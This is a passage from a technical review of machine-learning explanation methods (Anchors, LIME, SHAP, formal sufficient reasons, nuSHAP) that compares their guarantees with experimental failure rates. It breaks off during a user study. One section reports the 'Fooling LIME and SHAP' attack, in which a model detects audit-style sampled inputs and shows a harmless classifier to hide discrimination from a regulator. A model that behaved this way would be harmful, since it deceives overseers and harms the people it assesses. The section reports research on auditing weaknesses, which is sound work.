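They did this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported a precision of about 0.99 on all three. According to Ignatiev's summary, the precision found by counting averaged 0.87 on lending, 0.75 on recidivism and 0.67 on adult.

Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs close to the instance, those that differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. The anchors' averages rose to 0.92, 0.80 and 0.81, as one would expect of a local method, but were still well below 0.99.

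These figures are estimates. The formal guarantee the researchers chose for ApproxMC3 allows a count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8 and holds with only 80% confidence. In earlier tests, the typical error was about 4%, far too small to explain the gaps.

The counts don't show that Anchors estimated its own precision badly, because Anchors measures precision with the free features filled in from real records, while the counts give an absurd combination of values the same weight as a common one. The two precisions of "poor grades" in the admissions example, 99.3% and 87.5%, differed for the same reason.

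### What did Anchors promise?

Ribeiro and colleagues promised that, with high probability, their explanations would have a precision of at least 95% on inputs from the sampling distribution. They tested this on real records they had not used to train the models or produce the explanations. The table compares their results with those of the two stricter tests.

| Dataset | Average precision on new records | Average precision near the instance, by counting | Average precision over all inputs, by counting | Anchors with at least one exception |
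|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 95.6–96.2% | 81% | 67% | 80.5% |
| lending | 96.7–99.7% | 92% | 87% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 93.4–95.8% | 80% | 75% | 99.4% |

The columns come from different models, so small differences between them mean little. The first column gives the range for logistic regression, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network.

Anchors roughly met its own standard of 95% precision. Average precision reached 95% for seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest average was 93.4%. However, that standard applies to each rule, and many rules can fall short even when the average is 95%. The rule for reptiles probably fell short too, since birds are a common case.

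The 99.4% in the last column means that almost every anchor on recidivism has an exception somewhere among all possible inputs, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. The first column shows that such exceptions are uncommon among real records. A lender predicting next month's decisions should care more about the first column, while an applicant appealing a rejection should care more about the last.

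LIME is designed for local fidelity, not sufficiency, which is the property XPlainer tested. It does reasonably well at approximation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* reports that, on seven classification datasets, LIME's errors are about the same as, or lower than, those of the paper's own method with the same limit on features. That method is at a disadvantage because, unlike LIME, it must match the model exactly at the instance.

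People may read too much into LIME's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applied each LIME explanation to every new record, however different it was from the original. This user predicted the model's decision correctly only 66% to 81% of the time. The records were real, so impossible inputs did not cause the failures.

### Failures very close to the instance

Heuristic explanations that fail only far from the instance should pass a test that stays close to it. Bassan and colleagues ran such a test on their three image networks, within the same tiny distances they used for their proved explanations. They tested Anchors and SIS, another method that samples inputs to look for a small, nearly sufficient set of features.

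| Dataset | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | SIS, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 22% | 323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 554 |
| GTSRB | 17% | 6% | 95 |

At most a quarter of the heuristic explanations were sufficient, even though a person could not have told the altered images from the originals. On MNIST, SIS also took longer than the 122 seconds needed for a proved explanation.

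These failures are harder to dismiss as far-fetched, but they are still compatible with what Anchors guarantees. A verifier searches for the worst possible combination of tiny changes, which random sampling might not hit in a million attempts. On images, Anchors doesn't sample such changes at all, since it pastes in parts of other pictures. The 3% figure also reflects the poor robustness of the CIFAR-10 network. If almost any image has a near-copy that the network classifies differently, a short explanation is unlikely to be sufficient.

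They also compared the explanations with human annotations of the traffic sign's location in each GTSRB image. About 93% of the pixels in their proved explanations were in the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This overlap doesn't measure correctness, because a network may rely on the background, but the result suggests that heuristic explanations don't compensate for their lack of rigour by being more plausible.

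### Rules that contradict each other

Sometimes one can tell without looking at the model that an anchor has an exception. If one anchor predicts "admit", another predicts "reject" and some input fits both, at least one of them is wrong about that input. In the admissions example with a precision threshold of 0.70, "work experience and first application" is an acceptable rule for admission and "poor grades" for rejection, and the applicant + + − − fits both.

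Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that such conflicts were possible but thought them unlikely, partly because each rule has high precision. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked with a solver and found that Anchors does not prevent them. They gave the solver basic facts about the features, such as that a length of 17 can't also be above 30, so that it would not report conflicts that require contradictory values.

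Both rules may still meet the 95% threshold when they conflict, since the inputs they share may be among the exceptions that each rule allows. But a user who receives both can't tell which to believe. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

Two other recent comparisons do not establish how often heuristic explanations fail. *Extending XReason* (2025), a paper on detecting network intrusions, compared feature rankings from LIME and SHAP with those from a logic-based method. It reports average rank correlations of only 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. These results show that the methods disagree, but not that LIME and SHAP are wrong, because their scores are not meant to identify sufficient reasons. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchors with two logic-based methods only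 on speed and explanation length. It leaves out correctness because the logic-based explanations are correct by construction, so it provides no new failure rate for Anchors.

### Models that behave differently when sampled

In the cases discussed so far, nobody was trying to make the explanations fail. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to hide a discriminatory model from a regulator who can query the model but not inspect its internals.

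Their attack works because altered copies often look unlike real records. The company trains a detector to tell the two apart, then uses it to send records that look real to the discriminatory classifier and those that look altered to a harmless one. Real people therefore face discrimination, while the explanations from LIME and SHAP are based mostly on the harmless classifier.

One of the discriminatory classifiers used only race to label defendants in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida. The harmless classifier used a made-up feature unrelated to race. Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the made-up feature a weight of zero for one defendant. After the attack, it gave race zero and the made-up feature 0.42.

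The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place when the harmless classifier used a single feature. It also shows how often the combined model still made the same decision as the discriminatory one on new records.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME attack | Same decisions, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
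| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack worked less well on SHAP. When the harmless classifier used two made-up features, the attack hid race from SHAP in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, the requirement that the scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features. Changing LIME's kernel width did not stop the attack. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for both methods.

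LIME may meet its own standard even here, because it can accurately describe the combined model on the altered copies, where the made-up feature determines the decision. The explanation is still useless to the regulator because those copies do not represent the people the model is used to assess.

An explanation proved over the whole feature space would be harder to manipulate. If changing only a defendant's race reverses the decision, every sufficient reason for that decision must include race. The explanation might be long, because race determines the decision only when the rest of the record looks real. But the regulator would need the model's internals to compute it, and in this scenario the company provides only query access.

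## Can Shapley values mislead about which features matter?

Software can compute exact Shapley values from a tractable circuit, without sampling error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact values can mislead, because they can rank a feature that has no bearing on a decision above one that does. If so, better estimates would not help, because the problem is in how the scores are defined.

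Huang and Marques-Silva judge Shapley values by feature relevance. An irrelevant feature occurs in no sufficient reason and, by hitting-set duality, in no contrastive explanation, so guaranteeing or reversing the decision never requires it. They conclude that irrelevant features should score zero and that every relevant feature should have a nonzero score.

### An irrelevant feature with a score

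The classifier x₁ OR x₂ is a counterexample to this rule. For the instance (1, 0), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the only sufficient reason is {x₁} and x₂ is irrelevant. If unknown features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when x₁ is known, and 1/2 when only x₂ is known.

Revealing x₂ first lowers the expected output by 1/4, and revealing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, −1/8. Revealing x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and by 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3/8.

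Here the relevant feature at least has the larger score, but that isn't always so, even in the admissions example. The classifier rejects the applicant − − − +, who has good grades but none of the other three qualifications. The sufficient reasons for the rejection are {W, F} and {W, E}.

| Feature value | Sufficient reasons that contain it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| No work experience | 2 | −35/96 |
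| Not a first application | 1 | −7/96 |
| Failed exam | 1 | −7/96 |
| Good grades | 0 | 13/96 |

The classifier rejects everyone who has neither work experience nor a pass in the exam, whatever their grades. Yet ranking these features by the size of their scores puts good grades second, ahead of the failed exam.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example of the opposite error. A hypothetical college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Two decision trees predict one activity for every honours student and none for other students unless they study arts. For non-honours arts students, the first tree predicts four activities if they come from a non-urban household and seven if they come from an urban one. The second tree predicts two and three, respectively.

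The student has honours status, comes from an urban household and studies sciences, so both trees predict one activity. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, which can change only if that status changes.

| Feature value | Relevant? | Score, first tree | Score, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | yes | 0 | 0.278 |
| Urban household | no | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Studies sciences | no | −0.5 | −0.222 |

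In the first tree, the only feature that matters for the prediction has a Shapley value of zero. The trees make the same predictions for honours students, so the difference in Shapley values comes entirely from their predictions for arts students without honours.

The Shapley value for honours is exactly zero because its effects on the expected number of activities cancel out when weighted by the Shapley formula. The first tree predicts about 1.42 activities on average, so learning first that the student has honours lowers the expected number to 1. If one already knows that the student comes from an urban household, learning about honours lowers it from 1.67 to 1. But if one already knows that the student studies sciences, learning about honours raises it from 0.5 to 1.

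An irrelevant feature can also have a score of any size. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a July talk, gives the example of a tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. For the instance (1, 1), x₁ has a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature, x₂, has a score of α, which can be any nonzero number.

Shapley values can mislead about which features matter even when a model's output has no sudden jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a continuous model of two real-valued features.

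### How often does it happen?

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an early version of the 2024 article, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features, each with 16 instances. They compared every feature's exact Shapley value, under a uniform distribution, with its relevance. In the table, a feature outranks another if its score is further from zero.

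| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of instances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |
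| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The middle column makes the problem look more common than it is, because one bad instance out of 16 is enough for a function to count. The last column divides the total number of cases by the number of instances, which gives an upper limit on the share of instances affected, since one instance can contain several cases. Non-zero scores for irrelevant features are therefore normal, but wrong rankings affect at most one instance in ten.

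Most of these functions also don't resemble trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, therefore examined two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the medical tree (about 20%) and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to the other (about 17%). Both rates are higher than the limit for random functions, but they count every possible input equally, however unlikely it is in practice.

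Some of these errors are large. For one patient, the medical tree's decision has two sufficient reasons: age and place of residence, or age and the absence of vomiting. Residence and vomiting have Shapley values of 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, is irrelevant to the decision but has a value of −0.143.

Other misleading rankings would hardly matter to anyone. For two other patients, place of residence is relevant but has a Shapley value of exactly zero. It occurs in only one of the four sufficient reasons, the longest, and in both cases petechiae alone would have been enough for the diagnosis. The irrelevant features that outrank it have values of −0.0003 and 0.0004.

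### What does "importance" mean?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that all these scores are correct. In the first example, x₂ = 0 does lower the expected output when x₁ is unknown, and −1/8 is the correct average effect. The score measures how the feature shifts the model's expected output, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees this decision.

The first question can be worth asking. The rejected applicant + + − − has work experience, which is irrelevant to the rejection but scores 15/96. From this score, the applicant can learn that work experience counted in their favour, though not by enough. The sufficient reason, a failed exam and poor grades, leaves this out. The negative score for the patient without petechiae also makes sense, because petechiae are enough for the diagnosis in other cases and their absence is evidence against it.

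The examples don't contradict the mathematics either. Shapley values are guaranteed to give a feature a score of zero if revealing it never changes the expected output, whatever else one knows. In x₁ OR x₂, revealing x₂ does change the expected output, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Marques-Silva agrees that Shapley's theory is correct and blames the choice of v(S), the payoff assigned to each set of features.

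Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two kinds of importance are simply different measures. They reply that a feature never needed to keep or change a decision should not count as important in any sense. Their reply is plausible if the user wants to know what to change, but it assumes the definition in dispute.

Marques-Silva and Huang also reject the suggestion that a score's sign resolves the problem. In their example, the output is yes if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is no because the last three features are all 0. Feature x₁ is irrelevant, yet it scores 0.172, while the others score −0.120 each. They argue that x₁ plays no part in producing the no or in changing it, whatever the sign of its score.

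But the sign of a score helps a careful reader. The positive score for x₁ shows that it favoured a yes, so a reader who looks only at features that favoured the actual decision would find the correct three. This also works for the applicant with good grades. In the table, ranking errors between scores with the same sign affect at most 1.1% of instances, compared with 10.0% for all ranking errors.

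The scores for the honours student are harder to defend. A score of zero has no sign, and a feature can get one either because it has no effect or because its large effects cancel out. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley-based explanations in 2010, wrote that "any effect the features might have" on the output would show up in the scores. The first tree shows that this is false. At best, the score explains why the prediction is below the average of 1.42, but someone who asks "why one activity?" probably isn't asking about that.

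The developers' case for SHAP rests mainly on its formal properties. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) argues that SHAP values are the only consistent attributions with several desirable properties, and shows that popular alternatives can lower a feature's score when its effect on the model grows. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to those alternatives, but it doesn't show that the scores identify relevant features. The paper also acknowledges that methods giving one score per feature must divide interaction effects among the features.

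Létoffé and colleagues quote one group of researchers who acknowledge the criticism but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for the most significant conclusions based on SHAP to be reassessed. They are right that citations don't refute a counterexample, but small counterexamples don't show that any particular discovery is wrong, especially if the researchers confirmed it by other means.

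The criticism had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that it was rejected by NeurIPS, where Lundberg and Lee had presented SHAP, and recommends reading the public reviews. Journals published versions of the argument the following year. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey by other researchers, lists misleading scores "under certain model structures" among the limitations of Shapley values, along with sensitivity to correlated features.

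### Scoring sufficient sets

The critics' repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S). Their first attempt replaced the model's output with 1 if an input gets the same class as the instance and 0 otherwise, so the scores no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the other classes. In the college example, the honours student's status then scores 1/2 and the other two features score zero. The scores for x₁ OR x₂ don't change, because the output was already 1 for the instance's class and 0 for the other. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the problems with yes/no classifiers remain.

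The second attempt uses sufficiency itself:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0

A sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are held fixed, so no feature can have a negative effect and effects cannot cancel out. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, when it completes a sufficient reason, so its score is positive. The scores always add up to 1.

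| Instance | Ordinary Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂, (1, 0) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| First college tree, the honours student | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Admissions (W, F, E, G), − − − + | −35/96, −7/96, −7/96, 13/96 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |
| Admissions, + + − − | 15/96, 7/96, −25/96, −33/96 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Admissions, + + + + | 19/96, 11/96, 11/96, 19/96 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 |

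The corrected scores also differ between the admissions classifier and the strange classifier, even though the two have the same Shapley values for + + + +. In the strange classifier, only the full set of four features is sufficient, so each feature gets a score of 1/4.

Political scientists have long used the same calculation to measure voting power. Each feature corresponds to a voter, and a sufficient set of features corresponds to a coalition with enough votes to pass a motion. If voters join a coalition in random order, a voter's power is the probability of being the one who turns it into a winning coalition. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) explores this connection. Other measures of voting power, such as the Banzhaf index, can give different scores, so it is still necessary to choose a measure.

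The corrected scores are sometimes more closely related to SHAP than the dispute suggests. For + + + +, they equal the ordinary Shapley values from comparing the applicant with a reference who has none of the four features. The two match because no qualification ever counts against an applicant in this classifier, so a set is sufficient exactly when someone with only those qualifications would get in.

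But the correction discards information. For + + − −, it no longer shows that work experience counted in the applicant's favour. It also treats a set with a single exception among trillions of inputs the same as a set that fails half the time. The ordinary values would better serve a user who wants to know what usually drives a model's output.

### nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and records how often each feature completes a sufficient set. With the settings used in the tests, an estimate has at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true score. No polynomial-time method is known for computing the scores exactly.

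This procedure needs so many sufficiency checks that it would take too long for a complex model if each one required a proof. nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, as Marques-Silva does for models too large to verify.

An incomplete sample can bring back the error that the new scores were meant to remove. If the sample contains every applicant except + + + −, poor grades alone seem sufficient to reject + + − −. They then score 1 and the failed exam scores 0, although each should score 1/2. The 98.5% guarantee covers errors from the random orders, but not from inputs missing from the sample.

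Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using 50 instances from each tabular dataset and 20 images from MNIST. To make the comparison fair, they gave nuSHAP the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They used rank-biased overlap to measure how similar the two feature rankings were. This measure ranges from 0 to 1, and here it gave most weight to the top three features. The table shows six of the datasets, with SHAP's features ranked by the size of their scores. The column for random rankings is calculated from the number of features.

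| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Expected from random rankings | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. This is fair for MNIST but too strong for several of the other datasets. On spambase, a dataset for detecting spam, the overlap is more than ten times what chance would produce.

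SHAP and nuSHAP estimate different quantities, so their results would differ even if both were perfectly accurate. A low overlap therefore does not support Marques-Silva's claim that SHAP's results are "of very poor quality". Testing SHAP's accuracy would require comparing its results with exact Shapley values, and testing nuSHAP's would require sufficiency checks over the whole feature space. Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype in July 2026.

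## What does the guarantee leave out?

nuSHAP checks sufficiency against a sample because a proof over the whole feature space costs too much. Where such a proof is affordable, critics still have objections. It covers inputs that can't occur, and the resulting explanation may be too long to read. A true explanation may not help the person who receives it, and the software that produced it may have bugs.

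### Exceptions that cannot occur

Suppose the university lets only applicants with good grades take the entrance exam. Then no applicant can be + + + −, which means passing the exam with poor grades. This applicant was the only exception to "poor grades" as an explanation for rejecting + + − −. The plain definition still requires the explanation to include the failed exam, because the classifier would admit + + + −.

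The contrastive explanations have a worse problem, because they can involve impossible changes. In one of them, passing the exam would have been enough to get in, but nobody with poor grades can pass the exam at this university.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, deal with this by adding domain constraints, which are statements about the combinations of feature values that can occur. If φ(x) is true for exactly those combinations, a set of features S is sufficient under the constraints if

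for every x in the feature space: if φ(x) is true and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A contrastive explanation must also lead to an input for which φ is true. In the example, φ means "has good grades or has not passed the exam". Poor grades are now the only sufficient reason for the rejection, and {G} is the only contrastive explanation.

Yu and colleagues prove that hitting-set duality still holds after this change. They also prove that every plain sufficient reason contains one that is sufficient under the constraints, so the shortest sufficient reason either stays the same length or gets shorter. Every contrastive explanation that respects the constraints contains a plain contrastive explanation, so the shortest contrastive explanation either stays the same length or gets longer.

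A solver can add φ to its list of constraints. Gorji and Rubin had earlier combined constraints with a compiled decision diagram, but compilation limited them to much smaller models.

Few datasets come with a list of constraints, so Yu and colleagues extract them from the training data. Their program removes the class column and treats one feature value at a time, such as "married", as if it were the class. It looks for short if-then rules that predict this value with no exceptions in the data, such as "if husband, then married". It finds about 2,000 rules per dataset on average. The average rule was right more than 99% of the time on records held back for testing.

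If each of 2,000 rules holds for 99% of new people, the average new person still breaks 20 of them, although a few unusual people may account for most of the failures. An explanation's guarantee doesn't cover anyone who breaks a rule it depends on. Yu and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that finds the rules behind each explanation by removing one rule at a time and checking whether the explanation is still sufficient.

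An example from the paper shows why a user should inspect those rules. A model predicts a low income for unmarried men who are not listed as husbands and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man who is not in a family, the plain sufficient reason consists of marital status, relationship and sex. The rule "if a man is not in a family, he is separated" makes marital status redundant. This rule fits all six records in the paper's illustration, but only one of them describes a man who is not in a family, and any bachelor who lives alone would break it.

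### How constraints change the results

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used 24 public datasets in 62 versions, which differed in how they divided numerical features into intervals. They explained decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks. The table shows the average number of features in the shortest explanations of boosted trees.

| Dataset | Sufficient reason, plain | Sufficient reason, with constraints | Contrastive, plain | Contrastive, with constraints |
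|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

For binarized networks on the adult dataset, the average sufficient reason shrank from 7.51 features to 3.00. Without constraints, changing a single feature was nearly always enough to reverse a boosted-tree decision. On the adult and lending datasets, reversing a decision usually took two changes when the altered features had to describe a person who could exist.

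Yu and colleagues also checked LIME, SHAP and Anchors with and without the constraints. For LIME and SHAP, they took all the features whose scores favoured the decision as the explanation. The table shows the average percentage of sufficient explanations across the datasets.

| Method | Decision lists, plain | With constraints | Boosted trees, plain | With constraints | Binarized networks, plain | With constraints |
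|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% | 31% | 38% | 61% | 8% | 48% |
| SHAP | 49% | 92% | 73% | 94% | 59% | 95% |
| Anchors | 24% | 74% | 14% | 73% | 7% | 70% |

About two-thirds of Anchors' failures disappeared with constraints, so the failure rates that XPlainer found without them probably overstate how often heuristic explanations go wrong for people who could exist. But more than a quarter of the anchors still failed, and the true share may be higher, since an incorrect constraint can exclude a real exception.

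SHAP's results look better than they are, because taking every feature with a favourable score can produce a long list, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of correct heuristic explanations contained unnecessary features, often many.

The rigorous explanations were usually faster to compute as well. With constraints, a rigorous explanation of a binarized network took 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors and 183 for SHAP. SHAP was faster only on boosted trees, where it took 0.006 seconds compared with 0.08 for the rigorous method.

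A less obvious drawback of constraints is that the explanation is no longer only about the model. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes when at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. For the instance (1, 1, 0), the plain sufficient reason is a = 1 and b = 1. But if c is 0 only when a and b are both 1, then c = 0 is sufficient by itself, even though a 0 can only count against a yes in this model. This explanation holds for every input that can occur, but the plain definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the model works.

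### Giving up certainty for brevity

Constraints remove impossible exceptions, but a rare exception that could happen still makes an explanation longer. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that one feature can determine a decision 99% of the time even when only the full set of features always determines it.

One compromise is to require precision above a chosen threshold, such as 95%, or equal to it, instead of 100%. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set that meets the threshold and has no smaller subset that also meets it. Anchors uses the same kind of threshold but doesn't guarantee that its rules are minimal.

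The weaker, probabilistic condition is usually harder to work with than the strict one, because fixing more features can lower the precision. Marques-Silva names this lack of monotonicity as one of the challenges of the probabilistic definition.

Adding features to an explanation can lower its precision, as the rejection of + + − − shows. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, "poor grades" has a precision of 87.5%. Adding the applicant's work experience lowers this to 75%, and adding the first application lowers it to 50%.

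Suppose the deletion algorithm uses a threshold of 85% and tries freeing the failed exam first. The other three features have a precision of only 50%, so the algorithm keeps the exam. It also keeps the grades, but removes work experience and first application. It stops at "failed exam and poor grades", although poor grades alone would now meet the threshold. This can't happen with the plain definition, because a feature that the algorithm has kept never becomes removable later.

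Going through the features again would fix this case, but not all cases. Suppose a payment system approves a purchase when the card and the shop are both domestic or both foreign. One card in ten and one shop in ten are foreign, independently of each other. For a foreign card in a foreign shop, the two facts together have a precision of 100%, either one alone has 10%, and the empty set has 82%. With a threshold of 80%, the empty set is enough, but a program that drops one feature at a time can't get there because dropping either fact lowers the precision to 10%.

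Proving that a set is minimal may require checking all its subsets. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) describe exact computation as "most often unrealistic". They give efficient algorithms for finding locally minimal explanations, from which no single feature can be dropped. In the payment example, "foreign card and foreign shop" is locally minimal.

Short explanations are also hard to compute. As Blanc and colleagues summarize the results, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it is NPᴾᴾ-complete to decide whether a circuit's decision has an explanation of at most k features with a given precision. Such problems combine a search over sets of features with a count over inputs. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even always find an explanation within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the shortest length, where d is the number of features, for any α above zero. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that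 factor is about 500.

The contrast is sharpest for naive Bayes. Its plain sufficient reasons are easy to compute, but *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) cites a proof that just computing the precision of a given set is NP-hard, even if the inputs also follow a naive Bayes distribution.

### A bound from the average output

Wang and colleagues avoid computing precision by using EP, the average probability that the model outputs when the named features are fixed and the rest follow the data distribution. For boosted trees, one can compute EP efficiently if a probabilistic circuit represents that distribution. Such a circuit is learned from data and is related to the tractable Boolean circuits, but it computes probabilities instead of yes/no answers.

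EP also provides a lower limit on precision. Let T be the threshold for a yes and U an upper limit on the model's output while the named features stay fixed. If p is the precision, a share p of the outputs is at most U and the rest are below T, so

EP ≤ p·U + (1 − p)·T, and therefore p ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T)

In the admissions example with equally likely applicants, the four who have W and G receive an average probability of 0.966 and a maximum of 0.997. With T = 0.5, these values imply that the precision of {W, G} is at least 0.94, and its true precision is 1. For {W, F}, the lower bound is 0.41, although the true precision is 0.75.

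Wang and colleagues' program searches sets of at most k features for one with the highest EP. They tested it on a boosted-tree model that distinguishes handwritten threes from fives, and on another for the adult dataset with 11 features. They estimated the precision of each digit explanation from 10,000 samples.

| Dataset | Method | Features named | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | shortest sufficient reason | 4.3 | 1.00 |
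| adult | Anchors | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| adult | highest EP | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| adult | highest EP | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| digits | Anchors, aiming for 0.95 | chosen by Anchors | 0.66 |
| digits | highest EP | as many as Anchors | 0.86 |
| digits | highest EP | at most 10 | 0.99 |
| digits | highest EP | at most 20 | 1.00 |

On the adult dataset, accepting 95% precision instead of 100% cut the explanation's length by more than half. For the digits, ten pixels were nearly always enough on realistic images. The 1.00 for 20 pixels is a rounded estimate, so it doesn't prove that 20 pixels are always enough.

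The comparison with Anchors is less one-sided than the digit results suggest. Wang and colleagues measured precision under the distribution their own method optimizes for, while Anchors samples a different kind of altered image. On the adult dataset, Anchors met its target and did slightly better than their method with two features.

### Guarantees from queries alone

Blanc and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee explanations of high precision and limited length without access to the model's internals. It relies on an imaginary decision tree that makes nearly the same decisions as the model. A tree 40 levels deep can have a trillion leaves, far too many to build. But explaining one instance requires only the path it follows, which has at most 40 tests, and the algorithm can find that path by querying the model.

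At each step, the algorithm chooses the feature that, once fixed, makes the output least sensitive to random changes in the other inputs. Suppose a model with 50 yes/no features outputs yes only when exactly one of the first two is yes. If every feature has a 10% chance of flipping, the output changes 18% of the time. Fixing one of the first two features lowers this to 10%, while fixing any of the other 48 leaves it at 18%, so the algorithm can identify which features matter.

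Precision alone gives a search no such hint, because each feature on its own has a precision of 50%. Blanc and colleagues point out that for some models whose decisions depend on about two features, the greedy search in Anchors can return a rule with a large share of all the features.

When the algorithm reaches the end of the path, it samples inputs to check the precision and returns nothing if the precision is too low. It succeeds on all but a small share of instances, and the size of that share can be chosen. When it succeeds, the length of the explanation is at most polynomial in the average length of the model's shortest sufficient reasons, the inverse of the allowed error, and the inverse of the share of instances on which it may fail. The number of queries also depends polynomially on the number of features.

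This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on some instances and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest explanation for any particular one. The theorem also assumes yes/no features and equally likely inputs, so it gives impossible applicants as much weight as real ones.

These methods combine features of heuristic and rigorous explanations. The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues queries and samples as Anchors does, but it also has a theorem about the length of its explanations. Unlike anchors, its rules can't contradict each other, because different paths through one tree never cover the same input. However, it can't rule out every exception to those rules.

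### Do true explanations help people?

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* cites a review of recent research on explanations. That 2026 paper reports that 97% of the reviewed works described explanations as serving users, but that most of them included no user study.

Work on rigorous explanations has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and describe their shorter explanations as "presumably easier to interpret". Few studies, if any, seem to compare how people use proved and heuristic explanations.

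The closest evidence comes from Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who varied how correct an explanation was in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place. A simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it had. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve as important, and in the less correct versions the highlight was shifted away from the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more curves, where guessing would be right half the time.

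| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
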